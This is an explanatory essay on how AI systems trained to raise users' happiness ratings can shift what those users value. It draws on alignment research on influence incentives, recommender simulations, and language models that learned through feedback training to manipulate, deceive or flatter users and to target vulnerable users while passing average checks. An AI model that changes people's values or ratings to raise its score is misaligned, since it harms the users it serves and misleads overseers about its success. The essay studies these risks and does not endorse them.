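# When an AI that promotes happiness changes what people mean by happiness

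## How pursuing someone's happiness can change what they mean by it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems give people advice, company or coaching, and developers can train such systems to make their users happier. A system with that aim needs a working account of happiness, which it usually learns from what people say, choose and rate highly over some period. Its help can then change a person's habits and expectations, and with them the person's idea of a happy life. After that change, the account the system learned may no longer match the person's own.

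Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbot companies should offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They suggest following up with users days or weeks after a conversation, and using the answers first to evaluate the system and later, where the measures prove valid, to train it. These answers would reveal advice that pleased users at first but disappointed them afterwards. However, by the time users answer, the advice may also have changed what they mean by happiness.

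Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, treats human preferences as fixed targets. They object that people partly form their preferences while using a system, so the system helps to produce the signals it is optimising. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe one way this happens. Preferences shape behaviour, but people also often do something first and come to like it afterwards. For example, someone whose assistant keeps their evenings free may come to prize quiet evenings without anyone having argued for them.

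### Level and conception

A person's level of happiness is how well their life is going by some standard. Their conception of happiness is that standard, which covers what counts as part of being happy, how much each part matters, and what level is good enough. A rating such as 7 out of 10 depends on both, so it can rise because the person's life got better or because their standard changed.

Health researchers ran into this problem when patients with life-threatening diseases reported that their quality of life was stable or even improving. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes three changes that can explain such answers.

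Recalibration is a change in the standard a person uses to rate something. For example, a man might rate the quiet of his flat at 8 out of 10, spend a week in a mountain cabin, and then rate the flat a 6 when he gets home, even though it is no noisier than before.

Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of happiness matters to someone. A new mother may still want a promotion and enjoy dinners with friends, but time at home now matters more to her than either.

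Reconceptualization changes what a person thinks happiness consists of. Someone who used to think of happiness as feeling cheerful might come to include being useful to others, and would then count a tiring day spent looking after a sick neighbour as a happy one.

Health researchers commonly call the three together response shift, though Vanier and colleagues use the term only for the resulting gap between the change in people's answers and the change in what those answers are supposed to measure. The three can be hard to separate. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, found that reconceptualization commonly occurred with reprioritization. None of the three is a fault in itself. People revise their idea of a good life when they grow up, fall ill or make new friends, and they are often glad they did.

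### Happiness as a bundle of features

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats happiness as a label for a collection of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to feel content, smile, have more of certain chemicals in the brain, and say in surveys that they are happy. People haven't needed to mention other features, such as being a living creature with some continuity of experience, because everyone who has been happy so far has had them.

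People can treat any one feature of happiness as a sign of the others as long as the features occur together, but in unusual cases they don't. Few people would doubt that someone with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling. It is harder to decide whether the word "happy" applies to a person who cannot form new memories, or to a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. Speakers can extend the word to cover a new case or coin a different word for it. Armstrong's instinct is to include the person and leave out the program.

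Choices about how to define happiness matter more when happiness is a target, the quantity an AI has to increase. A dictionary definition that left out people with amnesia would be too narrow, but an AI that used the same definition could sacrifice those people's contentment to its other goals without lowering its score.

Armstrong uses the term model splintering for cases like this, where features that used to occur together no longer do, so the label no longer clearly applies. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates it with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain accompanied it. Then medicine advanced, and a person whose heart had stopped could be walking around the next day. A police AI that used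 the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and if they ever learned to rebuild brains, the definition would have to change again.

The primer recommends fixing this with concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this, but in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong gave temperature as an example of a concept that can be extended in more than one way. The everyday remark that it feels hot today leads both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warmth feels.

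Splintering becomes a practical danger when it affects the reward function, the rule that scores each action or outcome. Training pushes an AI to make that score as high as possible. Armstrong's simplest example of this reward splintering is an AI that talks with people, who then click a button to record whether they feel happy or disappointed. A happy click earns the AI 1 and a disappointed one 0. Later the AI learns that the people who click "happy" are almost always the ones who smiled. At first it makes no difference whether the reward stands for clicks or smiles. Then some people smile and leave without clicking, while others are bored and click at random. The two reward functions, one based on clicks and the other on smiles, both fit all of the training data, but they now give high scores to different behaviour.

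In that example the features separate without the AI doing anything. Armstrong says an AI's own policy, or how it chooses actions, can also break the correlations. In the AXRP interview, he described a toy version in which an AI learns from pictures where smiling people appear with the word "happy" and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the writing and puts "happy" under unsmiling faces, a combination that never appeared in its training.

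Another of Armstrong's examples is an AI with the goal of enforcing the law. While the AI is weak, it has to take the content of the law as given. If it becomes powerful, its choices can change the law too, and he would want it to be especially cautious there. The same can happen with a person's conception of happiness. The AI takes it as given when first learning it, but after a year of daily assistance, the AI's own actions have partly shaped it.

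### The case of Ines

In an invented example, Ines counts friendship, achievement and calm as the parts of happiness. She rates each from 0 to 10 and gives each a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Her happiness is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes a questionnaire that uses this arithmetic, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life. Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them according to importance. The overall index multiplies each area's weight by its rating and adds up the results.

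At the start, Ines weights friendship at 0.5, achievement at 0.3 and calm at 0.2. Her ratings are 7, 6 and 5, so her happiness is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.3.

She then spends a year with an AI assistant that aims to increase her happiness. It helps her decline invitations, drop a stressful project and keep her evenings quiet. By the end, her ratings are 4, 5 and 9. Her priorities have also changed, and her weights are now 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Her happiness by those weights is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.7.

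| | Life at the start (7, 6, 5) | Life after a year (4, 5, 9) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her earlier weights | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 |
| By her later weights | 5.4 | 7.7 | +2.3 |

Ines's own reports rise from 6.3, at the top left of the table, to 7.7, at the bottom right. That rise of 1.4 combines a change in her life with a change in her weights, and it can be divided between them in two ways. If we count the change in her life first, her life got worse by 1.0 and the new weights then added 2.4. If we count the change in her weights first, the new weights took 0.9 off the score of her old life, and her life then improved by 2.3. Both accounts add up to 1.4, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. To decide whether the assistant succeeded, someone has to choose an anchor, the conception of happiness by which to judge it.

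This case is simpler than a real one would be because Ines has only reprioritized. A 5 for calm means the same at both dates, and her list still has the same three items. After months of quiet, a real person might also recalibrate and give a 3 to the kind of week that used to earn a 5. Then even the ratings from the two dates would not be comparable.

The numbers also don't show whether the change was good. Perhaps Ines had been exhausting herself with a social life she did not much enjoy, and the year helped her see it. Or perhaps calm was the easiest of the three for an assistant to supply, and she learned to make do with it.

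### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose the assistant keeps the concept of happiness it learned at the start. It calculates that Ines's happiness has fallen from 6.3 to 5.3 and tries to raise it again. By the old weights, one point of friendship is worth two and a half points of calm, so a plan that raises friendship from 4 to 5 and lowers calm from 9 to 7 improves her score from 5.3 to 5.4. By the weights Ines now holds, the same plan lowers her score from 7.7 to 6.4. The assistant fills her calendar with dinners to promote a kind of happiness she no longer recognises. Telling it that she was content as she was would not help, because its target doesn't take her current views into account.

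An assistant that relearns the concept from Ines's reports would leave her evenings alone, but it would make a mistake in measuring its success. It records a rise from 6.3 to 7.7 and counts the year as a success. If it also applies the new weights to its old records, the rise looks larger, from 5.4 to 7.7. Both calculations ignore the assistant's own part in changing the weights, so it counts its influence on Ines as a benefit to her.

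Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied the general form of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They observe that when a system learns its reward function while maximising it, the system can also optimise the human's feedback. Their running example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask, and doesn't really learn anything from the answer.

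They call this kind of learning process riggable. A process is uninfluenceable when the correct reward function depends only on facts outside the system's control, so that asking a question can reveal the answer without changing it. Ines's conception of happiness more or less met that condition on the day she first used the assistant, but a year later it no longer did. This holds even if the assistant changed her by accident. Whether training can also reward an AI for causing such changes is a separate question.

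*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes two objectives that closely match the two assistants. Let R(θ, e) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to an event e, where θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can get different scores at different times because θ changes. The initial reward objective adds up R(θ₀, e) over all events, where θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the outset. This corresponds to the assistant that keeps the old concept. The real-time reward objective scores each event by the person's state of mind when it happens, which is roughly what the relearning assistant does. If θ never changed, the two objectives would be identical.

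### Why this differs from ordinary splintering

Concept extrapolation cannot deal with Ines as it deals with death or smiles, because in those cases the old labels remain valid. The conversations that people marked as happy are still good examples of happy conversations, and nearly everyone who was dead by the standard of 1850 is dead by today's standard. The old labels do not settle the new cases, but an AI can ask people about those and act cautiously until it has an answer.

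Ines's new labels contradict her old ones. She now gives 5.4 to the life she rated 6.3 a year ago, and a year ago she would have given 5.3 to the life she now rates 7.7. If she had been asked at each date which life was happier, she would have given opposite answers, even with both lives clearly described to her. More questions will not settle which life is happier, because they will only confirm that her view has changed.

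When several extrapolations remain open, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, so that the AI does tolerably well by all of them. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, tested this with the example of a person's bank balance. Under one extrapolation, the person always wants the balance to be high, while under another, they want it high until a certain moment and low after that. No compromise can satisfy both once the moment has passed. Armstrong agreed that combining does not really work for directly opposed values. He added that a real reversal should leave some evidence in what the person says and does, and that an AI can basically ignore a reversal without such evidence.

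That is a fair answer to a hypothetical reversal. It helps less with Ines, whose change of mind shows in her reports and in how she spends her evenings. Her two conceptions of happiness are also less starkly opposed than the two wishes about the bank balance. Under either set of weights, more friendship or more calm is a gain if she gives up nothing else for it. The conceptions conflict when she has to give up some calm for more friendship, or the reverse, and an assistant that manages her calendar makes that trade every time it accepts or declines an invitation.

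## Why training can reward an AI for changing the person it serves

An assistant that keeps someone's evenings free will probably change that person a little, as most things people use every day do. If the change raises the assistant's score, training will favour whatever behaviour causes it, even if its developers never intended the change.

### Side effects and rewarded influence

Suppose developers score Ines's assistant by the number of evenings it keeps free. She comes to value calm more over the year, but this is a side effect, because the assistant would have earned the same score if her priorities had not changed.

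Now suppose they score the assistant by her own rating of her life. By the end of the year, her new weights have added 2.4 points to that rating, so training reinforces whatever the assistant did to change her weights, which makes this a case of rewarded influence.

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an AI has an influence incentive whenever every best-scoring way for it to act changes how the person evaluates things. The assistant from the previous section that counts free evenings could therefore have one too. They chose the broad definition because the person is changed whether the influence is rewarded or is only a side effect. Some earlier work had assumed that side effects are milder than rewarded influence, but Carroll and colleagues point to a simulated recommender system where that assumption fails.

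Neither kind of influence has to be harmful. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the data they later receive, and give a collision alarm as a beneficial example. The alarm is meant to make its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid crashes. They also warn against overcorrecting. They often prefer to remove an AI's incentive to change people's preferences, rather than give it an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

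### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in, such as the possible contents of Ines's calendar.
- A, the set of actions open to the AI, such as declining an invitation.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′), the reward function, which scores each such step.

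A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, over a planning horizon of H steps. R does not depend on Ines's state of mind, so the same week gets the same score however much she changes.

Carroll and colleagues remove that restriction in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a set Θ of the states of mind θ that the person could reach. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so one action can change both the calendar and Ines's state of mind. The single reward function becomes a family of functions R_θ, one for each state of mind. Ines's earlier and later weights would correspond to two of these functions.

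This makes it less clear what the best policy is. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gets the highest total reward when R_θ scores every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach, that policy is clearly the best. If no policy is, the situation is normatively ambiguous. Ines's case is ambiguous because her earlier and later weights favour different calendars.

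To train an AI in an ambiguous situation, developers have to pick an objective U(ξ), which scores a whole history ξ of states, states of mind and actions. In these symbols, the real-time reward objective, which the relearning assistant roughly followed, is:

U_RT(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, up to step H

Developers often make this choice without noticing. A recommender system trained to collect clicks over a long period uses roughly the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Kanwal and Tran observe that other common methods favour preferences from other times, such as earlier ones when an AI learns from demonstrations and later ones when it learns from ratings given after an interaction.

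Influence also needs a point of comparison, since people change without any help from an AI. The model uses an inaction baseline, which is how the person would have changed had the AI done nothing. In symbols, let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing, and let P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) be the probability of each possible sequence of states of mind under policy π. A policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

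An assistant influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have without it. If Ines would have come to love quiet evenings at the same pace without the assistant, it has not influenced her in this sense. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

The baseline can be difficult to apply. A recommender system has to show something, so it has no obvious way of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default in one of their examples, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

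### The conspiracy example

Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. His two states of mind score the AI's actions very differently:

| Bob's state of mind | AI leaves him alone | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
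| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Bob begins in his natural state, so he scores the first act of influence at −100. That act makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over H steps, constant influence gives a total reward of 100H − 200, while leaving him alone gives 10H.

| Steps | Always leave him alone | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
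| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence is the better policy over three or more steps, as the main text of the paper says. One table in the appendix shows it as better from two steps and another shows it as better at every horizon, but over two steps influence earns a reward of 0 and inaction earns 20.

A fixed penalty larger than Bob's −100 would only delay the result. If the first act of influence carried a penalty of 1,000, influence would still win from the thirteenth step. Someone might argue that if Bob hates the thought of spending years as a conspiracy theorist, the penalty should grow with the horizon to reflect all those years. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob would then be entitled to raise his own scores in response, and the two versions of Bob could outbid each other for ever.

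The appendix gives a much more welcome example of an AI changing what someone wants. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through her phone, and does not want her AI personal trainer to bother her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Her rewards are identical to Bob's, so no calculation based only on them could show that the trainer is acceptable and the conspiracy theories are not.

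A less familiar example from the appendix is more troubling for anyone who wants to maximise happiness ratings. A person in their original state of mind rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. In the influenced state, they rate them 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states, so the case is unambiguous. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone produces a total of 50, while influencing them until the last step and then leaving them alone produces 185, because the changed person rates everything 20 points higher. This is the simplest form of recalibration. An AI trained on people's ratings could increase its reward by making them rate more generously, without giving them anything they prefer.

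### When influence pays in the long run

In Theorem 1, Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the real-time objective. It applies when there are finitely many states and actions and only two states of mind, the original and the changed. The AI must also be able to reach a point where a particular action changes the person, each action must have only one possible outcome, and the change must be permanent.

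The theorem concerns the average reward per step over an endless run. If some policy's average after the change exceeds the best average possible without the change by more than some positive amount ε, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies change the person.

The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a recurring gain. Reaching the changed state takes a limited number of steps, so the AI loses only a limited amount of reward on the way. Afterwards, it gains at least ε per step on average, which over enough steps outweighs any fixed loss.

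Suppose that without changing Ines, her assistant can give her a life she rates at 6.3 a week at best. It can also steer her towards the quieter life, which she rates at 5.3 a week for ten weeks, while she still holds her old weights, and at 7.7 after her weights shift for good. Compared with leaving her unchanged, the assistant loses 10 points over the ten weeks and then gains 1.4 a week, so it comes out ahead in the eighth week after the shift.

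The theorem is narrower than this suggests. It doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops, although the calculation for him gives the same result. It also describes the best policy for an objective, which a real training run may never find. But its main condition is easy to meet, because the AI only needs to be able to bring the person into a lasting state of mind that is easier to please than their present one.

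### How far ahead the AI plans

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of the horizon, and not all of them support the short horizon that Theorem 1 might suggest developers should use.

A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's idea of success takes twenty conversations, an AI trained over a horizon of five conversations cannot discover how to do it.

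Second, a longer horizon gives influence more time to repay its cost, as it does with Bob.

Third, a system with a longer horizon can account for drawbacks that it would miss with a shorter one. Their example is clickbait, which gets more engagement from a user today but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations and less engaged later. A system that always looks only one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while one that always looks at least two steps ahead serves ordinary news. If the system knows when the interaction will end, it serves news until the final step and then switches to clickbait, because it has no later engagement to lose.

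YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a system learn to make people addicted, so reducing one kind of influence can introduce another.

Lengthening the horizon can make the same kind of influence more rewarding than inaction, and lengthening it further can reverse this. In one constructed case, inaction earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. Influence earns more in total than inaction only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

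Making an AI short-sighted therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI is short-sighted. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. The system seems to make one choice at a time, but each time the company deploys it, collects new data and retrains the predictions, its policy for the whole session improves. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. Real sites don't fully meet either condition, so how far this happens in practice is unknown.

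Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that ratings of single conversations miss slow effects on users' emotional baselines, sense of self and relationships. They want developers to aim at long-term well-being instead. That would address the hidden harms in the clickbait example, but it could also strengthen the incentive in Theorem 1. If developers measure long-term well-being by how people later rate their own lives, an AI can raise the ratings by changing the people who give them. The follow-up surveys that Anderson and colleagues propose would have the same weakness once developers trained AIs on the answers.

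### Experiments on recommender systems

Krueger and colleagues ran an early test of whether learning algorithms act on such incentives. They call an incentive hidden if an algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they wanted to know what makes an algorithm start acting on hidden incentives.

In one test, an algorithm had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable at the next step, so an algorithm could improve its future score by giving a bad answer now. In another test, an algorithm played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gave a higher immediate reward, but cooperating led to a higher reward at the next step. The researchers set the algorithm to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have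 defected.

Ordinary algorithms almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present reward to make their future easier, even though their individual objectives had not changed. A learner that had made this sacrifice earlier was likely to be doing well when the selection happened, so it was copied. Even without this selection, one simple algorithm, Q-learning, kept making the sacrifice 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

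The researchers then built a simulated news site, where showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic and could make them more or less loyal to the site. Over 20 trials, learners trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit this incentive. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, had worked in the simpler tests but did not work on the news site.

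In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a system gained from such influence and evaluated the influence from other points of view. They simulated users, representing each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. All the users started near the same direction and gradually moved towards tastes that the recommendations made convenient. In some parts of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve.

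The researchers trained three recommenders. The first maximised immediate engagement, and the second maximised engagement over the long run. The third was also trained for the long run, but its objective had two additional terms. One scored the recommendations by users' initial tastes, and the other by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations, a rough inaction baseline. The totals below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories.

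| Engagement scored by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tastes users had at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best by the standard it was trained on and worst by the other two. It had moved users to a part of the circle where it could serve them well, but what it served was worth almost nothing by their earlier preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users the same way, but less. The terms added to the third recommender's training largely prevented this, though it got about 30% less engagement than the long-run recommender. The result shows that developers can train against this kind of influence if they can estimate it, although the third recommender's good scores are unsurprising because it was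 trained to maximise those measures.

To find out whether they could, the researchers trained a model to infer users' tastes from their past choices and then trained recommenders inside that model. When they tested those recommenders on the original simulated users, the three scores summed to 15.52 with the added terms and 3.36 without them.

In both studies, the researchers designed the simulation so that influence was possible. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that their simulated users were bound to change and that the experiment was about how much more they changed. Carroll and colleagues set up their recommender study so that long-run training would act on its incentives. They also knew their users' true tastes, which nobody knows for real people. The experiments therefore show that learning algorithms can raise their scores by influencing users, but not how often commercial systems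 do so.

### Experiments on language models

Language models can influence people in many more ways than a list of articles can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of responses that earn high rewards. The rewards came from simulated users' feedback, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

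In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the AI being trained can't tell which users want validation. Their training environment comes close to rewarding an AI for making people happy. A language model played users with personal problems and reported their emotional state as a score, and the final score was the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%.

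They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same. The figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix.

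The models had become readier to take anyone's side, whether or not the poster was at fault, but no worse at telling the two groups apart. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect users. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly singled out users who wanted validation instead, much as Williams and Carroll had found. It endorsed at least 96% of these users, whether or not they were at fault.

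Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the released models differ from their originals in several ways. Standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not detect the change in the models Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves.

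Sycophancy may not come only from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before such training. Zhang and colleagues' comparison between user mixes avoids this problem because every model started from the same point and only the users differed.

But pleasing someone is different from changing what pleases them. Zhang and colleagues' validation-seekers wanted validation from the start, and the model learned to supply it. A model can also get a thumbs-up by deceiving a user without changing what that user values. These experiments show that training on people's reactions can reward behaviour those people would object to, but they don't show a model learning to change a user's idea of happiness because the new one is easier to satisfy.

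Simulated users are also a questionable guide to how a long relationship would develop. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite a growing body of work that considers them promising for training. However, *PRISM-X* (2026) compared them with human users and found that the humans became only gently more sycophantic over a conversation, and that they and the model reinforced each other. Simulated users became highly sycophantic almost at once, and when they grew more so, the model drew back at its next turn. A study of how conceptions of happiness change would need to capture accurately the mutual influence that builds up over many conversations.

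### From preferences to conceptions of happiness

The formal argument also applies to happiness, because it doesn't depend on which kind of evaluation changes. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a person's conception of happiness is part of θ. Training rewards influence on that conception only if the score depends on the person's current conception, the AI can shift it, and some conceptions are easier to satisfy than others. The first condition holds for any system trained on how happy people say they are. The third is plausible, since an assistant can supply calm more easily than friendship.

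The model is less helpful for describing what has changed. It defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn from them at that moment, and current techniques also pick up hunger, passing moods and mistaken beliefs. Someone who rates their life lower before lunch would count as having a different reward function, even though their conception of happiness is much the same. The model also represents both recalibration and reprioritization as a change from one R_θ to another. Reconceptualization is even harder to represent. If Ines began to count being useful to others as part of happiness, her new reward function could reflect that only if the states in S already recorded whether she was useful to anyone.

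The experiments carry over less well. A taste for certain articles can shift within a few clicks in a simulation, but a person's view of what makes life go well may be tied to their upbringing, friends and religion. It might change much more slowly, or revert once the AI is gone. In terms of the theorem, the changed state might be hard to reach or might not last. Simulations can't settle this, because their designers decide how easily the simulated users change.

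People also have preferences about how they change. Ines might want to become calmer but not to stop caring about her friends. The model can represent such preferences only indirectly, through her scores for the AI's actions, because its reward functions do not score changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that its reward functions can score these changes.

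## The case for keeping the earlier conception

The simplest standard for judging Ines's happiness is the conception of happiness she had on the day she started using the assistant, because she accepted its help on those terms. She wanted a life in which friendship counted for as much as achievement and calm together, and she might have turned down an assistant that would give her mostly calm and lead her to prefer it.

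The assistant also helped form her later weights but not her earlier ones, so a score that uses the later weights may partly reward it for its influence on her.

If a person's original conception of happiness sets every score, the AI appears to lose its reward for changing that conception, because a later change of mind seems to add nothing to the score.

### Requests meant to outlast a change of mind

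Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with an invented user, Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should respect her original wish or her present one.

In a second version, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. Nothing has gone wrong in her final opinion, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help. Judging the assistant by her original wishes explains why it failed her.

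People often have good reason to limit their own future choices. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who know they will face temptation value ways to bind themselves, such as keeping no junk food at home, while those who favour the present because the future is uncertain prefer to stay flexible. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies the same idea to AI through the story of Odysseus, who binds himself before he hears the Sirens because he knows their song will overpower him. On this account, an AI should generally let people revise its values but can refuse a revision from someone whose surroundings have predictably captured them.

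However, these cases support the earlier request because it expresses a deeper preference, not because it came first. If Alice had asked for fast food on Monday and then, after seeing her doctor on Tuesday, asked for healthy meals, nobody would hold her to Monday's request. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and values. Alice's wish for fast food is a short-term want, and her wish to look after herself goes deeper.

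Ines consented to the assistant's help, but she never asked it to hold her to her original weights or to ignore whatever she might say a year later. Her love of quiet evenings has grown over a year, so it is hardly a passing craving.

### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who wants to bind his older self, even against a clear-headed change of mind. The man expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that the man she made the promise to no longer exists, and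 that her husband is only that man's later self.

In middle age, he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife might well feel she has to refuse, because agreeing would betray the young man she married.

Parfit compares this with a person who asks you never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. You can refuse them later because addiction clouds their judgment. But when nothing clouds a person's judgment, most of us believe they can always release us from a promise we made to them. The husband is thinking clearly, so his wife remains bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

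Parfit's theory of personal identity allows for that possibility. On his view, psychological links such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits are what matter in a person's survival over time. These links vary in strength, and when they become weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of a later self.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses this theory to challenge the example. Parfit also thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. Beck points out that the husband keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so he may keep some of his right to release his wife. Twenty years will have changed her too, which could weaken her commitment.

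Beck's objection creates a dilemma for anyone who applies the example to Ines. If she is the same person she was a year ago, she can release the assistant from whatever it agreed to do, and if she has become someone else, the earlier Ines had no right to plan her evenings. She is much more likely to be the same person, since a year with the assistant has changed her priorities but left her memories and most of her character intact.

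A defender could reply that a promise binds the helper and leaves the later self free. This is fair for Alice's assistant, which only withholds its help, so she can still walk to a burger bar. But the reply fits poorly when an assistant keeps filling Ines's calendar with dinners she no longer wants.

### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families face a real version of this conflict. An advance directive is a person's written instructions for their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a typical case. A woman who identifies deeply with her intellect states that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and listening to music, so her directive conflicts with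 her present interests.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) observed that we can consider a patient with dementia as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that we may reach conflicting conclusions about what is best for her. In later work, he gave authority to the earlier self.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and they expire, so satisfying a woman's childhood wish to play with dolls doesn't benefit her as an adult. Critical interests concern whether the things a person values come about, even if the person isn't there to enjoy them. For example, after a sailor dies, it still makes sense to preserve, for his sake, the wooden boat he cared about.

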